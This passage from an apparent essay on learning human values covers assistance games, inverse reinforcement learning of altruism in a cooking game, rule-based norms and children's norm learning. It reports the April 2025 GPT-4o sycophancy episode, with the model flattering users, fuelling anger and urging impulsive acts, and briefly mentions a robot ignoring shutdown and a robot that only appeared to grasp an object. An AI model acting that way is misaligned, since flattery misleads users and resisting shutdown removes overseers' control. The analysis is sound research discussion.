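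But people aren't always signalling. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot watching someone walk along a pavement beside some grass. If walking on the grass is fine, a person who isn't teaching might take either route, so seeing them on the pavement should raise the robot's probability that the grass is off limits only from 1/2 to 2/3. A robot that expects teaching would be certain the grass is off limits, because a teacher would have walked on it to show that it was fine.

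Milli and Dragan proved that mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is never better than mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person, as long as the teacher's behaviour helps a robot that takes it at face value. They then used the coloured-tile data to test a robot that assumes people are teaching and one that takes their actions at face value. Even when people were trying to teach, the second robot did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. People taught in different ways, and the model of a teacher didn't fit all of them.

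### Predicting the house and planning the next block

Laidlaw and colleagues avoided choosing between these assumptions by using recordings to learn how people build. Five people built 18 houses, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping. The builder saw the plan as a transparent blueprint that the helper couldn't see, and the two could communicate only through their actions in the game.

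The researchers used these recordings to make a simulated person for the assistant to practise with. A network that only imitated the recordings worked too slowly, finishing 41% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. Simulated people that only maximised reward finished nearly everything in that time but predicted real people's actions poorly. Assistants trained with them were the least helpful, which is another example of how a wrong model of human rationality can make an assistant worse. The best simulated person combined imitation with a search for useful actions and finished 75%.

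The assistant itself is a neural network with a memory of everything both players have done. At each step it produces four things:

- a probability for each kind of block at every position in the finished house
- a prediction of the person's next action
- a first guess at its own best action
- an estimate of how many points the two will earn from then on

The assistant then plans by searching, much like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. AlphaZero is given the rules and what counts as winning, while this assistant has to rely on its predictions. It simulates taking an action, picks a likely response from the person, scores the result using its guesses about the house, and repeats this for many possible sequences of actions.

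Suppose the network gives a 75% chance that a position should hold stone and a 25% chance that it should stay empty. A correct block earns 1 point and a block placed where there should be empty space loses 1, so placing stone there is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points on average. The assistant might still do better to work elsewhere until the person's next few blocks make the answer clearer. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same trade-off in another building task, where an assistant can't help much if it infers the goal late but can do a lot of damage if it commits to the wrong goal early.

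Corrections are especially informative. In one session, the assistant built the stone walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and Laidlaw and colleagues report that the assistant then helped break the rest. Suppose the assistant had assigned a 70% probability to the walls being four blocks high and 30% to three. If a person breaks a block in the fourth row with probability 0.2 when the row is wrong and 0.01 when it's right, then one broken block raises the probability that the whole row is wrong from 30% to about 90%. A passive observer would not have built the extra row, so it would not have received this correction.

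Separating prediction from planning improved the results considerably. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that has to learn both at once from its score. PPO could build a house when it knew the plan, but with the plan hidden, most of its early blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. With a simulated person based on imitation alone, the best version of PPO built 7% of each house and AssistanceZero built 27%.

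### Results with simulated and real people

The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on the way companies build chatbots and coding tools. One learned to predict what a person would do next and acted when it was confident, like autocomplete. The other started from the first and then learned to imitate the experienced helper. All of them worked with the best simulated person on houses that they hadn't seen in training:

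| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitator had little to learn from, since the experienced player had helped with only nine houses. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test an assistant trained on people's preferences, because it's hard to judge a single move, such as a step to the left, by itself. The table therefore doesn't show that assistance games are better than the full method companies use for chatbots.

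Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitator and with an expert human helper, in random order. None of the helpers had seen the houses before. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. This is good evidence that the assistant could infer useful parts of a real person's goal from their actions, although the study was small and every participant was copying a plan the researchers had supplied.

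### Where the information came from

In the simulations, the person still built most of the house, and each block they placed showed a little more of the plan, so the assistant didn't get 1,330 bits from a few blocks. An observer who waited until the house was finished would know the plan exactly but have nothing left to help with. An assistant is useful only if it can predict the rest of the house from the part it has seen, which requires a good prior.

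Laidlaw and colleagues took the house plans for the assistant's prior from *CraftAssist* (2019), a dataset of 2,586 houses that people built in Minecraft. Each builder had 30 minutes and no instructions about what kind of house to make. Picking one house from a list of 2,586 takes only about 11.3 bits of information, and Laidlaw and colleagues probably used a shorter list, since many of the houses were too big for their grid.

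The researchers tested the assistant on houses they had kept out of training, so it couldn't just pick from the list and had to learn what houses have in common. Suppose a person has marked one corner of a wall, and the assistant knows that walls are solid rectangles of a single material, up to 8 blocks long and 8 high. With nine materials there are 8 × 8 × 9 = 576 possible walls, so identifying one takes about 9 bits. If each of the 64 positions could independently be empty or hold any material, it would take about 213 bits. Because the assistant knows what walls are like, it can infer the material from the person's first block and the length from a row along the ground, which leaves only 3 bits for the height.

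Most of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals would look like rubble. Someone who wanted to build one of these would have to place nearly every block themselves, because the assistant's knowledge of walls and roofs wouldn't help.

The assistant also learned from the true plans of its training houses. It practised on these houses for about eight million steps, and after each round the researchers adjusted the network's predictions towards the plans. This is like learning people's biases from tasks with known goals.

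A prior wasn't enough by itself. In one test, the researchers removed the network's memory, so it saw the current state of the building but not the sequence of actions that led to it. The assistant's contribution fell from 25.2% of the house to −0.6%, so it did slightly more harm than good. The assistant that predicted people's actions had also trained on simulated people building these houses, but it contributed very little.

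These results count against LaCroix's claim if it is read broadly to mean that wordless signals can never convey a goal in much detail. They don't count against the claim about robust alignment, because the number of possible goals is a poor measure of how complex someone's values are. A house plan can have hundreds of details, but they are all of the same kind, and they don't conflict with each other or change halfway through.

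### What would play the part of the houses for human values

A finished house is a complete record of the goal, so researchers can build a prior over houses by collecting finished ones. They have no similar collection of human values, because records of what people do don't establish what they want. Text is probably the closest substitute, but a prior built from text would depend on language even if users gave only wordless feedback. Designers could also list things people might care about, as they do for many robots.

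A prior based on what most people want also serves unusual people less well. Suppose one owner's wishes have a prior probability of one in a thousand and another's one in a million. The first owner must provide about 10 bits of evidence to make their wishes as likely as all the alternatives together, and the second about 20. An assistant that acts after 10 bits will probably help the first owner, but it may well do what somebody else would want when helping the second.

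If the prior gives someone's wishes a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's hypotheses about what people care about don't include distance from the table, so it may interpret the push as evidence about something else, such as distance from a laptop. The robot's uncertainty doesn't prevent this mistake, because it only covers which of those hypotheses is right, and all of them are wrong.

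Bobu and colleagues' solution uses β, the number in Jeon and colleagues' formula that measures how reliably a person picks better options. Designers usually fix β in advance, but their robot estimates it together with the objective. If the person's pushes look almost random under every hypothesis, the robot estimates a low β and learns less from them. The researchers tested this on a real robot arm, with both demonstrations and corrections.

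A low β is a useful warning, but it doesn't show what is missing, and it doesn't always appear when something is. Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot with many hypotheses can often explain a push fairly well with a wrong one and attribute the rest to noise. It would then need much more feedback, of different kinds, to find that no single hypothesis explained everything. Such an error could be serious. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a robot with a wrong prior or reward model may ignore even an instruction to shut down.

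AssistanceZero's network can represent any arrangement of the blocks it knows about, but its reward depends only on which blocks end up where. Suppose a player wants to build the roof alone because they enjoy it. If they break the roof blocks the assistant has placed, the assistant will probably infer that the player wants a different roof. Telling it "leave the roof to me" wouldn't help unless its designers had given it a way to represent that wish.

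Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, try to remove this limit by representing goals as sentences. A shopper might start by asking for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for 12, and later ask for it to be dairy-free. In a standard assistance game, the designers would have to list that final goal as a possibility before the conversation started. In Ma and colleagues' system, a language model proposes new goals during the conversation, drops the unlikely ones and ranks the rest. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also represents what users want in natural language.

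Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a similar approach for chatbots, but they would replace the house plans with a large collection of written descriptions of tasks that people might want done. Text is partly a convenient choice, since chatbots already work with it. It can also describe goals that don't fit on a grid, and a user could add one that nobody had listed.

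## Learning altruism by watching people play a cooking game

The Minecraft assistant learned where people wanted blocks. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested whether a system could learn altruism, which is closer to a moral value, by watching people. They recorded two groups playing a cooking game in which players could help a stranger but would be somewhat worse off for doing so, then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group.

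### Two kitchens and a bridge

The researchers adapted *Overcooked*, a commercial video game. Two chefs work in neighbouring kitchens, and each tries to deliver as many bowls of onion soup as possible in 60 seconds. A soup needs three onions and earns 10 points for the chef who delivers it. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The chef on the left can help by leaving an onion on a "bridge" between the kitchens, but this takes time away from making their own soup.

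Participants played on the left in the first round. They didn't know that the other chef was a computer program. It called for help whenever it walked past the bridge empty-handed. The researchers recruited 300 US adults online, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, and paid them all the same regardless of score. They expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research had found that Latinos in the US tend to put more weight on the group and White Americans more on personal achievement.

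In the first round, Latino participants shared on average about one onion for every four soups they delivered, and White participants shared about one for every seven (0.24 vs. 0.14 onions per soup; F = 11.81, p < 0.001).

Participants then played a round in the worse kitchen, where the program helped half of them and ignored the rest. When they returned to the better kitchen, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as before. The others' sharing didn't change significantly. In this last round, the difference between Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant.

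### From onions to a reward function

Oliveira and colleagues trained their system on only the first round, about five hours of play across all participants. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short pieces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Players shared the onion in 476 of these, or 16%. The researchers trained one reward function on the Latino participants' pieces and another on the White participants'. For comparison, they trained a third only on sharing and a fourth only on keeping.

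They used a maximum-entropy method with a small neural network as the reward function. An agent learns to play the game for the reward the network currently gives. The method then compares how often the agent and the people reached each situation, and adjusts the network to give more reward to situations people reached more often than the agent did. It repeats these steps until the agent plays much like the people did.

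The network didn't see the screen. It received 18 numbers that the researchers had chosen:

- the chef's position relative to the onions, the bridge and the stove (6 numbers)
- the direction the chef is facing (4)
- whether the chef is carrying an onion along the shortest path to the stove, and how far along (4)
- whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the chef has an onion and whether the other chef has one (4)

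Onions in the chef's own pot had a high value in both groups' reward functions. An onion on the bridge and the other chef having an onion were both worth more in the Latino participants' function than in the White participants'. On a scale where onions in one's own pot are worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino participants' function and 0.08 in the White participants'. In the comparison functions, it was worth 1 when the training data contained only sharing and 0 when they contained only keeping.

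These numbers are the values each group's reward function assigns to the other chef having an onion, not rates of sharing. The Latino participants shared about 1.7 times as much as the White participants, but the value for their group was more than three times as high.

### New kitchens and a donation task

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a system could reproduce each group's average behaviour by simply copying it. They therefore tested in two ways whether the reward functions worked in new situations.

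The researchers first moved the onions, the counters and the chef's starting position to make six new kitchens. Sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking with it in three of the kitchens, more in two, and about the same number in one. They compared the two reward functions by their *sharing ratio*, the average reward per step for sharing an onion divided by the average reward per step for cooking with it. Without further training, the Latino function had the higher ratio in all six kitchens.

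The other test replaced onions with money. At each of 100 steps, an agent could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent. Both had expenses of one or two units a step. The first agent's pay roughly covered its expenses, but the other agent earned far less than it spent. The first agent gained a point when it had money and lost a point when it ran out. It also received a bonus of 0.27 or 0.08, the value from the cooking game, when the other agent had money.

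The agent with the Latino participants' value donated more often, though both agents tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had run out. A rough calculation shows why the bonus matters. Suppose a donated unit gives the other agent money for one more step, and a giver that turns out to need the unit loses 2 points (the point for having money and the penalty for running out). Giving is then worthwhile for the agent with the 0.27 bonus if its chance of needing the unit is below 13.5%, and for the agent with the 0.08 bonus if that chance is below 4%.

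The researchers connected the two tasks by hand. They matched "other agent has onion" in the kitchen to "other agent has the resource" in the donation task, and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource". These choices are sensible, but others were possible. An onion in the pot will become soup, so it resembles money already spent at least as much as money saved. The donation task therefore shows what follows if helping with onions and helping with money are the same kind of act, which is the researchers' assumption and not something the system learned.

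The study also had no human players in the new kitchens or the donation task, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would have donated more than the White participants. Oliveira and colleagues write that if the Latino participants wouldn't have donated more, the AI is culturally misaligned. They cite an experiment in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

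### Whether the system learned a value

A player might share an onion because they sympathise with the other chef, think the layout is unfair, hope to get help later or want the calls for help to stop. These motives could all produce the same play in the kitchen, but they would lead to different behaviour in the donation task, where the poorer agent never asks for anything and can't return the favour. Oliveira and colleagues list the lack of information about people's beliefs and intentions as a limitation.

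The reward function also can't show whether one group cared more about the other chef or less about its own score, because only the ratio between these two concerns affects behaviour. Since participants earned nothing for their soups, some of those who shared may not have minded losing. The researchers suggest that paying people for each soup might change the difference between the groups.

The list of features already described much of what altruism meant in the game. The system could learn a concern for the other chef because its designers had given it a number for how the other chef was doing. If they had left out the numbers for an onion on the bridge and for the other chef having one, the system could still have reproduced some of the sharing by learning that it's good to carry onions towards the bridge. But it couldn't have applied that lesson to money, because a preference for one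 side of a kitchen has no equivalent in the donation task.

The researchers told the system what counts as helping, and it learned how much weight to give it. The system can balance that weight against the drawbacks of helping in a new kitchen, which it couldn't do if it had learned only how often people share. This is still less than a value in the ordinary sense. A generous person can usually recognise new ways of helping, such as keeping out of the other chef's way or telling them about a quicker route, and none of the 18 numbers represents those.

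### Group averages and cultures

Sharing varied much more within each group than between the groups. The standard deviation was 0.28 for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants, in both cases larger than the group's average. Since nobody can share fewer than zero onions, many people in both groups must have shared little or nothing, while a smaller number shared a lot. Based on the reported F value, group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation in sharing. A system that used someone's ethnicity to guess how generous they wanted it to be would often be wrong.

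A group's average behavior may not match that of any of its members. Suppose half of a group never shares onions and the other half shares one in three. A reward function fitted to all of them would produce an agent that shares about one in six, which is too generous for half the group and not generous enough for the rest.

Women made up 78% of the White participants but only 52% of the Latino participants. Men shared more than women, and in a supplementary analysis this effect was twice as large as the difference between the cultural groups. Latino participants still shared significantly more when the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics. However, the researchers sorted the AI's training data only by ethnicity, so part of the gap between 0.27 and 0.08 may come from gender.

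Even a perfectly measured average would describe only how a group of US internet users behaved in one minute of one game. Oliveira and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, one of the researchers, also calls it that in an interview with Joseph (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, and suggests that the "values" of a future AI will depend on who "raises" it.

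### What people do and what they endorse

What people do can differ from what they endorse. For example, the members of two communities might both share 16% of their onions. In one, people think they have a duty to help a disadvantaged chef and feel guilty about how rarely they do it. In the other, they regard each shared onion as a kindness that nobody could demand. Recordings of the two communities would look alike, so IRL would infer the same reward function for both. But a robot that kept all its onions would break a rule in the first community and do nothing wrong in the second.

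Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) made this kind of objection in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, eight years before the cooking study. They argue that people judge an action by its outcome and also by the agent's intentions and reasons, the norms that apply, and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Two players may both put the onion in their own pot, but one who didn't notice the call for help has an excuse, while one who noticed and ignored it may not. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem concerns a related gap, between what people do and what they want. Arnold and colleagues are concerned with the standards people hold one another to, which may require things they don't particularly want to do.

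They also point out that different actions can satisfy the same norm. Someone who sees a person in pain might call a nurse or rush over and hold their hand. A learner that compares only the movements would treat these as opposites.

IRL can also teach a system people's bad behaviour. Arnold and colleagues imagine a shopper who sees a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to them. Buying it gains 30 points. Stealing it gains 60 points, minus a penalty of 100 if the shop catches them. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, stealing is worth 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 50 points on average, and it remains the better option until the chance reaches 30%. A system that uses IRL to learn from such shoppers will learn to steal. In *AI Ethics* (2017), a blog post on the same subject, Kasenberg doubts that even enthusiasts for IRL would want it to be a robot's only source of moral norms, since people don't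 always do what's right.

Oliveira and colleagues accept that their method could pick up prejudice from the people it watches, and suggest filtering what the system observes and does. But a filter needs a standard for what counts as discrimination, and that standard can't just be what the group usually does. Someone has to supply it, which is close to what Arnold and colleagues recommend.

### Norms that depend on the past

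Standard IRL bases rewards only on the current situation, the latest action and its result, but many norms also depend on what happened earlier. Kasenberg gives the example of rent, which you don't owe if you have already paid this month. Two tenants could have the same bank balance on the 10th when only one of them has paid, and a reward based only on the date and the balance can't be right for both.

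Designers can fix this by adding a yes-or-no feature for whether the tenant has paid. But a system learning the norm has no advance information about which past facts matter. If it recorded all of them, no two situations would be the same and it couldn't generalise. Arnold and colleagues conclude that something other than IRL has to determine which past facts to record.

The cooking game contains a norm of this kind. People who had received help shared about twice as much afterwards, perhaps because they felt they should pass the favour on. None of the system's 18 numbers records whether a player has received help, so a reward function trained on the last round would have averaged over players who had been helped and players who hadn't. The researchers avoided the problem by training only on the first round. They could have added a feature for past help, but only because they already suspected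 it mattered.

### A proposal to combine rules and rewards

Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid system that learns from rewards but also stores norms as explicit rules. A rule can have the form

□(C → O φ)

where □ means "at every moment", C is the condition that activates the rule, O means "it is obligatory that" and φ is what has to be true. Replacing O with P or F makes the rule a permission or a prohibition. Because φ can refer to a sequence of events, a rule of this kind can cover rent. The system first looks for the behaviour that satisfies the rules as well as possible, and then chooses whatever earns the most reward within those limits.

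In the shop, a rule against leaving with unpaid goods would exclude stealing. The system would then choose between buying the trinket, which earns 30 points, and leaving empty-handed, which earns none. It would buy the trinket no matter how small the chance of being caught stealing. In a similar example from Arnold and colleagues, a learner on a 3 × 3 grid takes the longer route to a permitted goal instead of the shorter one to a forbidden goal.

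Explicit rules also help with accountability. Someone might ask a robot waiting in a queue what it is doing, why it is there or what the rules of queueing are. A system with only a reward function has no separate answers to these questions. If a system stores its rules, it can report which one it was following, and a person can correct that rule without retraining the whole system.

The cooking study partly answers this criticism. Anyone can see from the learned values that one agent gives more weight than the other to whether its neighbour has an onion, and Oliveira and colleagues present this as an advantage over large neural networks, which are hard to interpret. But the values are readable because the researchers chose readable features. The values also show only how strong a motive is, not whether the agent would be wrong to ignore it, so a value of 0.08 doesn't show whether the agent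 should apologise for keeping an onion.

The hybrid has difficulties too. Someone has to get the rules right, including exceptions for cases such as a customer who runs out of a burning shop holding a trinket. A rule that helping is good but optional also doesn't determine how often to help. Rewards are better suited to that, so in the kitchen a hybrid might use a rule to forbid taking the other chef's onions and a learned reward to decide how many of its own to give away. Arnold and colleagues supported the proposal with small worked examples, not an experiment.

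Their argument also doesn't imply that people have to explain norms in words, as LaCroix argues they do. Arnold and colleagues want the system to *represent* norms explicitly, in a logical notation. They think instructions in natural language would help it acquire norms, but that it could also infer some by observing people who follow them.

### How children learn norms

Researchers who favour learning by observation reply that children learn values this way. In the University of Washington's announcement of the cooking study, Meltzoff says that children's values are more "caught" than "taught", because parents model sharing and caring in general instead of training each act separately.

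Some evidence suggests that altruism appears before children can say much. *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff, 2020) describes an earlier study from the same university, in which an adult dropped pieces of fruit and reached for them in vain, without asking for help. Of 48 infants aged 19 months, 23 picked up some fruit and handed it over. Only one of 48 did so when the adult had thrown the fruit down on purpose. Infants with siblings, and those from cultural backgrounds that stress connection with others, gave more, but the researchers advise caution because the sample was small. The study also doesn't show how the infants came to be generous, and they had spent 19 months among people who talked to them.

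Babies also seem to connect behaviour with approval by 11 months. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, showed 11-month-olds cartoons in which two characters did the same thing with a pair of objects, such as knocking two balls together. A third character then copied them or did something different. The babies' pupils widened, a sign of surprise, when the pair rejected a character who had copied them or welcomed one who hadn't. How long the babies looked at the screen showed no such effect, so the evidence is fairly thin. Köster and Hepach also mention the objection that babies may only have learned what usually happens, without any sense of what should happen.

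But the babies in that experiment saw how characters reacted to one another. The cooking system's recordings contained only players' movements and where the onions went. Smiles and frowns are wordless too, so Arnold and colleagues' objection is stronger against learning from actions alone than against non-linguistic signals in general. A system that also recorded reactions might be able to distinguish the community where keeping an onion breaks a rule from the one where it doesn't.

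Children don't always use such reactions. Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014), in *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, distinguish *descriptive* norms, which are what most people do, from *injunctive* norms, which are what most people think one should do. They showed three-year-olds four adults getting a toy out of a box in one way and a fifth adult using a quicker way. The four then either approved of the quicker way, disapproved of it or stayed neutral. The children mostly copied the majority, whatever its reaction.

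Older children can adapt to what others do without changing their own standards. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) showed 99 children aged 9 to 11 a slideshow about an unfamiliar neighbourhood. In one version people put their rubbish in the bin and waited their turn, and in the other they dropped litter and pushed in. The children also formed expectations about behaviour the slides hadn't shown, such as recycling. When they divided 13 quarters with a child from the neighbourhood, those who had seen the littering version gave away a median of five, and the others gave a median of six. But the children's opinions about which behaviour was acceptable stayed the same, and the version they saw didn't affect how much they later helped the researchers with a dull task.

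IRL trained on those quarters alone would have assigned less concern for others to the children who saw the worse neighbourhood. It might then have applied this lower value in every new task, as the cooking agents applied 0.27 or 0.08 in the donation task. The children were less generous only in the place where that seemed normal. They also had some help from language, since each slide had a caption, such as "We saw this girl litter", and one caption mentioned a sign with the rule to take one sweet.

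The evidence from children therefore suggests that people learn a lot about norms by watching. It supports the cooking study's method less, because children start with much more than 18 numbers and a reward function. Adults do too. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), people inferred obligations and prohibitions from what others did, much as a Bayesian model predicted. But many were certain that a norm existed before they had seen anyone act, so a good part of their answer came from what they already believed.

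A learner that starts with the idea of a rule can do something similar. In the simulations of *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents considered a set of possible obligations and prohibitions and watched experienced agents to find out which were in force. They learned most of them within 300 steps, while earlier methods without explicit rules had needed millions. This combines observation with the kind of explicit norms that Arnold and colleagues wanted. But the agents often learned several overlapping rules where one would have been enough, and observation can mislead even such a learner. People may fail to meet an obligation because it's difficult, or avoid an action that nobody has forbidden. If no player ever takes an onion back from the bridge, a learner can't easily tell whether that would be wrong or whether nobody has wanted to.

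## Thumbs-up ratings and the flattering ChatGPT of April 2025

An AI system might learn more about what people approve of if it recorded their reactions as well as their actions. Chatbot companies already collect reactions on a large scale through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings when it trained a new version of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, which it released in April 2025. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within a week.

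### The update and its withdrawal

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pursuit of human approval, in which a model may make its answers look better to the person judging them without improving them. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days of the release, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. According to the longer account, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

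OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. To limit the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt that night, which is the set of written instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. The company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback sometimes favours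 agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. In its earlier account, OpenAI had attributed the problem simply to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account describes a version of the update trained without the thumbs-up reward, so it isn't clear how much that reward contributed to the flattery.

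OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good before the release, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company judges such tests by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. A model that had earned approval in training by flattering people would do well on these measures for the same reason. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test that measured sycophancy. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

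### How a wrong answer can earn more approval

People may click thumbs-up because an answer is correct, because it is friendly, because it agrees with them or because they are in a good mood. The click records all of these the same way. Training then makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely, whatever the reason for the rating. Agreeing with users is an especially easy way for a model to get approval because, unlike being right more often, it takes no extra knowledge.

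Here is an example with invented numbers. Users tell a chatbot what they believe and ask whether they are right. One version always answers accurately, and the other always agrees with the user.

| Situation | Share of conversations | Approval of the accurate version | Approval of the agreeable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is right | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| The user is wrong | 40% | 40% | 70% |

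Users approve of the accurate version in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64% of conversations, and of the agreeable version in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76%. Training on approval would therefore favour the agreeable version, although it gives a wrong answer in four conversations out of ten. Collecting more ratings would measure the 12-point gap more precisely but would not close it.

The result would change if users discovered the mistakes before rating the responses. But people usually ask because they don't know the answer, and they can rate the response immediately. The robot that only appeared to grasp an object earned approval in a similar way.

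Ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured it in 13 versions of openly available models, from base models, which had only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. Every base model tended to defer to a claim in its prompt. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from the base models but present in every version with further training. That training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preferences.

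*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested models after each training stage. In one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, a user saying "I've settled on" an option raised the model's agreement by 19 points before it trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and by 42 points afterwards. This shows that preference training can greatly increase agreement, although the training used comparisons between answers, not thumbs-up clicks.

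### Whether the signal or its weight was at fault

OpenAI's explanation suggests that the main fault was in how it balanced the signals. It still described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The invented example shows how much the balance can matter. Suppose training also uses an accuracy score, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the total reward is

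w × accuracy + (1 − w) × approval

where w is the weight on accuracy. When the user is wrong, the accurate answer earns w + 0.4(1 − w) and the agreeable one earns 0.7(1 − w). With a weight of 25%, the accurate answer wins by 0.55 to 0.525. With a weight of 20%, the agreeable answer wins by 0.56 to 0.52. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, which fits OpenAI's belief that several individually harmless changes had tipped the balance.

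But this works only if the other signals score the two answers differently. Suppose someone asks whether to send an angry message to their sister. If the other signals give the same score to encouraging them and urging them to wait, approval will determine which answer scores higher, however little weight it has. Much of the harm OpenAI described was of this kind, since fuelling someone's anger isn't a factual error.

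Some critics think the feedback itself is the problem. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further. It argues that judgements of which answer is better can't capture the full complexity of people's preferences, but do capture agreement, because agreement is simple and correlates with apparent quality. On this view, no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy.

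That conclusion seems too strong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how a bias in people's comparisons becomes a bias in the learned reward and then a larger bias in the model's behaviour. It also proposes a correction that stops training from increasing the model's agreement with the user, but otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce. If this works, developers could keep using biased ratings.

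However, someone first has to decide that the extra agreement is a fault. The ratings can't show this, because extra agreement raises them. OpenAI may be right that a better balance would have prevented the worst of the flattery, but the company needed some standard other than approval to know which balance was better. That standard is the kind of normative assumption Mindermann and Armstrong described.

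### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Companies can also infer what people like without asking them to rate anything. In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply, retweet or linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking gave people the tweets they said they wanted.

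They recruited 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. They answered questions about the emotions in each tweet, its politics and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations:

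| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm's feed. Engagement was some guide to what people wanted, since they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but it was misleading for political tweets. The algorithm's choices also made readers feel worse about people on the other side of politics.

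Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's twenty or so tweets, putting the ones the person said they wanted at the top. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. They also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side. Asking people what they want can therefore flatter them too, by showing them fewer opinions that challenge their own. The researchers had few tweets to choose from, though, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

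People in this survey could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", which is almost as simple as a thumbs-up. Their answers differed from engagement because the written question asked them to consider what they wanted to see in future. A thumbs-up button comes with no such question, so each person has to decide what they are rating.

### Faces, eyes and brain signals

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of chatbot users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some researchers therefore hope to learn from reactions that people have whether or not they click.

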